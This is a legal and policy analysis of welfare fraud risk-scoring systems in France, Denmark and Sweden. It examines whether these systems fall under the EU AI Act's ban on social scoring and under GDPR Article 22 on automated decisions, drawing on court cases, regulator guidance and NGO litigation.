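The older model's email variable was more vulnerable to challenge under the ban. The date of someone's last email is weak evidence of whether a family was overpaid, and it resembles the internet connection in the Commission's example. CNAF stopped using such data only with its 2026 model, eleven months after the ban took effect.

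The permission to use data that is "relevant for the allocation of the benefits" gives agencies wide latitude. Where a benefit depends on poverty or disability, information about a person's hardship is also what the agency may most easily use to score them. The condition therefore does little to protect the people critics of CNAF worry about most, such as those who work while drawing disability benefit.

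They would have to rely on the other condition, that the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate to their behaviour. The European Commission assesses this by asking how severely the treatment interferes with someone's rights, and whether this is proportionate to a legitimate aim. A literal comparison with behaviour doesn't suit these systems, because being disabled or divorced is not misconduct whose gravity can be weighed against an investigation. Any extra check on such a person could then count as disproportionate, which would ban nearly all risk scoring, and the Commission clearly does not intend that.

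On that approach, the kind of check matters as much as the score. A letter asking for a missing payslip would be easy to justify, but an unannounced home visit is much harder to defend, particularly as most flagged households turn out to have nothing to repay. CNAF could answer that checking payments is a legitimate aim and that national law governs its investigations.

The Commission's examples of disproportionate treatment are mostly more extreme. In one, an authority takes children from their families after minor lapses such as missed doctors' appointments. In another, modelled on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a tax authority scores people by low income and dual nationality, then stops their payments and demands the money back. Low income can be relevant to a benefit, so this example suggests that using relevant data is not a complete defence. But CNAF's critics would need evidence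 that its investigations cause harm on a comparable scale, or that the agency has no good reason for selecting the people it does.

The Swedish case is better evidence of unjustified selection. Its model selected women more often than men, although women made no more mistakes in the random sample. That is difficult to justify as a way of finding errors. But the agency no longer uses that model.

### The dispute over Denmark

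Amnesty International argued in a November 2024 report on Denmark that the Public Benefits Administration's fraud detection system probably falls under the ban. It wanted the authorities to stop using the system until they could establish that the ban did not apply, and asked the Commission to clarify what counts as social scoring. The agency rejected Amnesty's assessment and, according to Amnesty, did not adequately explain why.

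The Commission's guidelines, published three months later, support Amnesty on some of the Danish models more than others. The case is strongest against the model for foreign ties, because it takes relatives' emigration into account. A brother's move abroad ten years ago doesn't affect a recipient's right to a benefit, though the recipient's own move may well do so. This is close to the Commission's example of the foreign spouse.

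The "presumed partner" variable is easier to defend because shared addresses and children are evidence of whether two people live as a couple, which matters if the benefit is for single parents. The evidence may be poor in a particular case, but it is clearly relevant to eligibility.

The agency could also rely on the 2015 law that made its data mining possible, since the European Commission allows for scoring under national laws that specify which data are relevant. But permission to combine databases doesn't make everything in them relevant to fraud, and the national law must also comply with EU law. Jacobsen's point that nationality is only one of many variables is even weaker, because the tax system that the Commission's guidelines describe as banned also mixed relevant and irrelevant data.

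Amnesty therefore has a reasonable case against the foreign-ties model. It has not shown that everything the data mining unit does is social scoring, and the documents are so heavily redacted that it is difficult for anyone outside the agency to tell.

### Should the ban go further?

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) avoids these distinctions by calling for a ban on all risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. It defines risk profiling as assessing how likely people are to break a law or rule. That definition doesn't depend on AI or on where the data came from, so the ban would cover CNAF's model and probably the scorecards and spreadsheets that fall outside the AI Act.

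The main objection is that these systems select people because they resemble past offenders, not because of anything they have done. Amnesty International also argues that agencies cannot reliably measure fraud risk. Governments train models on administrative records that they collected for other purposes and that reflect earlier decisions about whom to suspect. On this view, better data or a fairness adjustment can't fix the problem. Amnesty even rejects CNAF's method, which bases risk profiles on random samples.

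The Suspicion Machines findings support part of Amnesty's argument. Rotterdam's label mixed fraud with honest mistakes, and Amsterdam's careful attempt to remove bias failed when the city used the model on real applicants. But Amnesty's claim that risk profiling does not deliver accurate predictions is too strong. CNAF's selections led to repayments more than twice as often as random checks, though the comparison is loose.

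That difference is also the best argument for allowing targeted checks. At CNAF's rates, 100 checks on flagged households would find 35 that have to repay something and 65 that owe nothing. Finding 35 through random checks would take about 233 checks, about 198 of them on households that owe nothing. Without targeting, an agency would have to check many more people who owe nothing or leave more overpayments to grow into debts.

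Random checks would at least spread the burden. Under a risk score, the 65 households are likely to be poorer or more often disabled than average, and the same families may be flagged repeatedly. Agencies could also act on specific facts, such as a declared income that doesn't match the tax record, and Amnesty's definition seems to allow this. This approach would miss some cases, but it would give the person something concrete to answer, unlike a score based on their family circumstances.

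The numbers make a total ban hard to justify for light checks, such as a request for documents, but they are a much weaker defence of home visits and searches of bank records. Requiring a specific discrepancy before an intrusive investigation would address most of Amnesty's concern and still let agencies target their requests for documents.

Governments have shown little interest in a wider ban so far. According to the European Commission's first review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most member states saw no need to change Article 5 when they met in May 2025, and nine confirmed this in writing. They explained that they had almost no experience of applying it. The Digital Omnibus nevertheless added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, both in force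 since 2 December 2026, according to the reference page *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

### The ban on predicting crime

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of their personality. This ban probably doesn't cover the Rotterdam or CNAF models. Benefit fraud can be a crime, but neither model predicted crime.

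Rotterdam trained its model on a label that included unintentional breaches. CNAF uses its model to find large, lasting overpayments, whatever the cause. The European Commission excludes predictions of administrative offences from the ban on certain crime predictions. It gives irregularities in public spending as an example, even if the investigation later turns up signs of a crime. It also says the ban concerns offences that people might commit in future or be committing now, while benefit checks are often meant to find errors that have already happened.

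The EU's Court of Justice can treat a penalty as criminal even if it is labelled administrative, depending on the nature of the offence and the severity of the punishment. If an agency trained a model only on cases of deliberate, punishable fraud, the model would be much more likely to fall under the ban. The Commission's examples of banned uses include a tax authority that uses double nationality, place of birth and number of children to look for criminal tax offences.

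The exception for human assessment would not help that agency much, because it only covers AI that supports an assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts" linked to a crime. An investigator who opens a file because of a risk score doesn't have those facts yet.

Rotterdam's failure to separate mistakes from fraud made its model worse and people's treatment less fair, yet it also helps to keep such a model outside the ban. Parts of the crime-prediction ban also don't apply in Denmark because of the country's opt-out from EU justice policy, according to *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* (2025), guidance from the Danish digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen.

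### Has anyone enforced the ban?

No authority is known to have applied the social scoring ban to a welfare agency. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis from around March 2026 by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found no announced enforcement of the ban against anyone. According to a June 2026 summary on the Portuguese government site digitalGOV, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review*, the Commission found no reported breaches of any part of Article 5.

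That doesn't mean every agency complies. Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, counted only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. Denmark was further ahead. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, which supervises the social scoring ban there, announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices, including in the telemarketing industry (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Nothing indicates that the Public Benefits Administration was inspected.

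Official sources give different dates for when enforcement could begin. The guidelines and the Danish authority list 2 August 2025 as the start date for penalties, while according to the Commission's review, the enforcement rules apply only from 2 August 2026. The dates probably differ because the Act's chapter on penalties took effect a year before its chapter on inspections and complaints. Both dates have now passed.

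Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority. The European Commission expects an agency under inspection to prove that its scoring is legitimate, including by disclosing what data it uses and where the data came from. This could make a considerable difference in Sweden and France, where the agencies withheld much of this information from reporters.

Whether the authority could fine a welfare agency depends on the country, because Article 99 lets each member state decide whether, and to what extent, its own public bodies can be fined. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million, or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for a company if that is higher. An order to stop using the model would help people on benefits more than a fine would. The Commission considers that they can ask a national court for such an order without waiting for a regulator to act.

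## Does GDPR Article 22 apply when an official makes the final decision?

Article 22 can apply if the official largely follows the score. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision when someone else relies on it heavily. In welfare, that reasoning is most likely to cover the choice of whom to investigate. A person usually makes the later decision to cut a benefit. The CJEU does not appear to have ruled yet on an agency that scores people for its own checks.

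### The rule and its exceptions

Article 22(1) protects people from decisions that a computer makes alone, by profiling or otherwise, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. An agency can therefore dispute that there was a decision, that it was solely automated, or that its effects were serious enough. A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if the person doesn't object.

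The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. A welfare agency would normally need such a law, and Article 22(2)(b) requires it to contain suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose such a law may serve. Under Article 22(4), even an authorised decision can't be based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require safeguards.

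### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, the company told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

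The CJEU, in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The calculation was profiling, and it affected people significantly because a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore counted as a decision in itself. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out that this conclusion depends on the German court's factual finding about how banks behave. If lenders often ignored the score, the result might be different.

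The judges had another reason, which is harder to apply to welfare. If the score only counted as preparation for a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. An agency that both scores and investigates has all this information, so it could argue that the judgment only closes a gap that arises when one organisation scores and another decides.

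SCHUFA probably also applies when the same agency calculates the score and makes the decision. The court's definition of a decision depends on how an act affects someone, and the effect is the same whoever does the calculation. Otherwise an agency could escape Article 22 by scoring people itself and having an official approve every name on the list. In France, CNAF calculates the scores and local family benefit funds (CAFs) carry out the checks, so the French system is not quite a single-agency case anyway. In November 2025 minutes published by CNAF, a working group of its ethics committee noted a real risk that the score will count as an automated decision if it proves decisive, even if a person intervenes.

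### Is selection for an investigation significant?

The Swedish agency's investigations can delay payments before a human makes the final decision, and Lighthouse Reports described parents left without enough to cover basic essentials. The agency argues that an investigation is no disadvantage because a human makes the final decision, but this doesn't account for the delays. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency has also said that people entitled to a benefit receive it whether or not the model flags them, but the money may still arrive too late for someone who needs it that month.

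CNAF argued similarly in court that a check simply requires someone to answer an investigator's requests. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, a December 2025 brief for the organisations suing the agency, quotes this and replies that investigators can enter homes and question neighbours. The Defender of Rights sided with the plaintiffs on this point, telling the court that checks cause anxiety, intrude on private life and can stigmatise people, so CNAF could not maintain that they have no significant effect.

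She is right that home visits are serious enough for Article 22, and checks that delay a payment are too. Lighter checks, such as the interviews Rotterdam describes, may not be. A court would have to look at what selection led to in practice.

### How closely do officials follow the score?

Computer Weekly reports that in Sweden, a high enough score automatically triggered an investigation. If so, the selection was solely automated, and someone challenging it would hardly need to rely on the SCHUFA judgment.

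French investigators have more choice. Each CAF gives its investigators a list of high-scoring files, and they decide which ones to open. CNAF gave the court figures on how often people are checked within twelve months of receiving a score, which La Quadrature du Net reproduces in part:

| Risk score | Share of people checked |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
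| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

CNAF's best evidence is that 37 percent of people in the top band were not checked, since the 63 percent who were is well below "almost all cases". The plaintiffs reply that Article 22 doesn't require every high score to lead to a check. They also object that the table combines CAFs with different cutoffs and all types of check, although most checks that start from a score are on-site investigations.

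The reason the 37 percent went unchecked matters more. If investigators read those files and saw no reason to go further, they were exercising judgment. But if they worked down the list until they ran out of time, the score determined who was investigated. The percentages don't show which happened. La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024), which opened the case, points to the second explanation. It says investigators have to check a target number of listed files, which encourages them to start with the highest scores.

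The plaintiffs also cite an internal CNAF study from October 2025. Most of the groups it covers made up about the same share of the people checked because of a score as of the people with the top 5 percent of scores. This suggests that human review changes little about which groups are investigated. It doesn't prove that a high score usually leads to a check, because investigators who picked names from the list at random would produce the same match.

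On these figures, CNAF's score has less influence than SCHUFA's had. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if they could show that investigators rarely reject a listed file on its merits.

### The later decision about the benefit

Article 22 is much harder to apply to the decision to cut or reclaim a benefit. By then an investigator has seen documents or visited a home, and has often found nothing wrong. Most of the households that CNAF flagged had nothing to repay, and most of the Danish cases ended without punishment, which would not happen if officials simply confirmed the model's predictions.

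The score can still influence an investigation. In a study for CNAF that La Quadrature du Net quotes, Vincent Dubois found that investigators tended to treat selection as a presumption of fraud and investigate accordingly. One CAF employee said some colleagues felt there must be something to find in a high-scoring case. This may make an investigation unfair without making its result automated. Stopping a payment as soon as the model flags someone would be different, because no official would have looked at any evidence yet.

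### Could national law authorise the scoring?

If Article 22 covers CNAF's selection, the agency needs an exception. Article 47 of the French data protection act permits automated individual administrative decisions if the authority follows certain transparency rules and uses no sensitive data. The plaintiffs argue that CNAF can't rely on Article 47, because a risk score is a decision in the GDPR's broad sense but not an administrative decision under French law.

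The ban on sensitive data is another obstacle. France's disability allowance requires an incapacity of at least 50 percent, so knowing that someone receives it reveals something about their health. The plaintiffs cite *Lindenapotheke*, a 2024 CJEU ruling that data count as health data if information about a person's health can be deduced from them. CNAF relies on earlier French decisions that took a narrower view.

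The government could try to solve the problem with a law that specifically authorises risk-based selection. According to the CJEU, such a law must provide for sound statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. It must also give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. A national law can't authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's general rules, including those on lawfulness and data minimisation.

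### What the agency would have to explain

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this requires in another credit case, in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen quotes the judges as requiring an account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A company that considers part of this a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings,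 top EU court says* (2025).

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025) accepted that it may be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result. With its regression, CNAF could easily tell a recipient which facts raised their score and whether a different answer would have kept it below the cutoff. Rotterdam's model is harder to describe, but the city could have changed one entry at a time to see how the score changed, as Lighthouse's reporters did.

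### The case against CNAF

In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International's French section, took CNAF to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, partly on the basis of Article 22. They had asked the agency in July to stop scoring recipients and received no decision.

They also argue that CNAF uses far too much data. Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing. CNAF's monthly scoring affects 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children, according to La Quadrature du Net. CNAF analysed 4,360 variables per recipient to build the model it used from 2020 until January 2026, and kept 41. The plaintiffs single out variables from older versions, such as the number of days on which someone logged in to the website. CNAF replied that its variables are directly linked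 to the purpose and that targeting makes checks more efficient.

The plaintiffs suggest random checks, or targeting based on fraud patterns that people have identified. But an alternative has to work about as well, and CNAF's random checks found overpayments less than half as often. Minimisation is therefore a better argument against particular variables than against scoring itself. CNAF's 2026 model doesn't use data on how people contact the agency. If it finds overpayments about as well as the old model, CNAF will struggle to show that it needed that data.

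The discrimination argument relies on a 2008 French law that prohibits discrimination on grounds including sex, disability, family situation and economic vulnerability. If the plaintiffs present facts that suggest discrimination, CNAF must show that its practice is justified. CNAF argues that this rule applies only if there are identified victims, and that being a student or receiving housing benefit is not a protected characteristic.

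In her October 2025 opinion, the Defender of Rights found the evidence strong enough to presume indirect discrimination and concluded that CNAF had not shown that checking protected groups more often was necessary and appropriate. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the European Network Against Racism (ENAR) claims that she "confirmed" the discrimination. That overstates her opinion, at least as the plaintiffs' own brief quotes it, because she found only that CNAF had failed to disprove discrimination.

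The two sides also disagree about what the scoring is for. CNAF told the court that the scoring is meant to fight fraud, while the plaintiffs point out that the model is used to find overpayments, most of which are honest mistakes. They argue that recovering money paid by mistake is a less important aim than fighting fraud and can't justify as much intrusion. CNAF's own description of its model supports the plaintiffs' account of the facts.

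ENAR and nine other organisations announced in January 2026 that they had joined the case. The written phase was due to close that month, and ENAR expected a hearing in the spring. No hearing or judgment was publicly known by early December. CNAF has since replaced the model that the plaintiffs originally challenged. According to La Quadrature du Net, CNAF published the new code on 15 January but was still defending the secrecy of its current code in a brief to the court five days later. The group has since requested the old model's code too.

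The plaintiffs want the Conseil d'État to refer questions to the CJEU if it has doubts. One question is whether Article 22 covers a public agency's scores when a cutoff determines who is listed for checks. The CJEU's answer would settle for the whole EU whether SCHUFA applies to agencies that score people for their own investigations.

### When Article 22 doesn't apply

People can ask for their personal data even if nobody has made an automated decision about them, and French recipients used this right to obtain their scores. But they have to know a score exists, and David Nolan of Amnesty International told Lighthouse Reports that most people flagged by an algorithm in Sweden were unaware of it. The GDPR most clearly requires agencies to tell people about automated decision-making without being asked when Article 22 applies, so an agency whose decisions fall outside Article 22 can disclose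 less.

Article 6 also requires a public agency to have a legal basis for its scoring. The French plaintiffs argue, as a fallback, that CNAF has none.

Opponents of welfare risk scoring can win in court without relying on Article 22, as they did in the Dutch SyRI case. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against benefit fraud, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance, partly because outsiders could not check how the risk model worked. It considered that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, and left open whether the report was an automated decision under the GDPR.

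The plaintiffs in France also invoke Article 8. CNAF is in a stronger position than the Dutch state was because it has published its new model's code, but that does less to justify the years in which it kept the previous model secret.

### Sweden's inspection ended without a ruling

The Swedish agency's own data protection officer questioned the legality of its system in 2020. The country's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025, which Computer Weekly attributes to findings by Lighthouse and Svenska Dagbladet. The agency stopped using the model during the inspection, and IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful.

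This is the clearest example of the series prompting a regulator to act, but it set no precedent. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the AI Act. That may be true, though the open inspection was another good reason to stop. The agency has no plans to bring the model back, because employers now send it data on absences.

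### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a Digital Omnibus separate from the one on AI. The proposal would reword Article 22 to list when solely automated decisions are allowed, and make it easier for companies to rely on the exception for contracts. It would keep the exception for decisions authorised by national law, so the change would affect lenders more than welfare agencies.

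A proposed change to access rights could matter more to people on benefits. It would let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An agency might try to use this to refuse recipients who request their scores to share them with journalists or campaigners.
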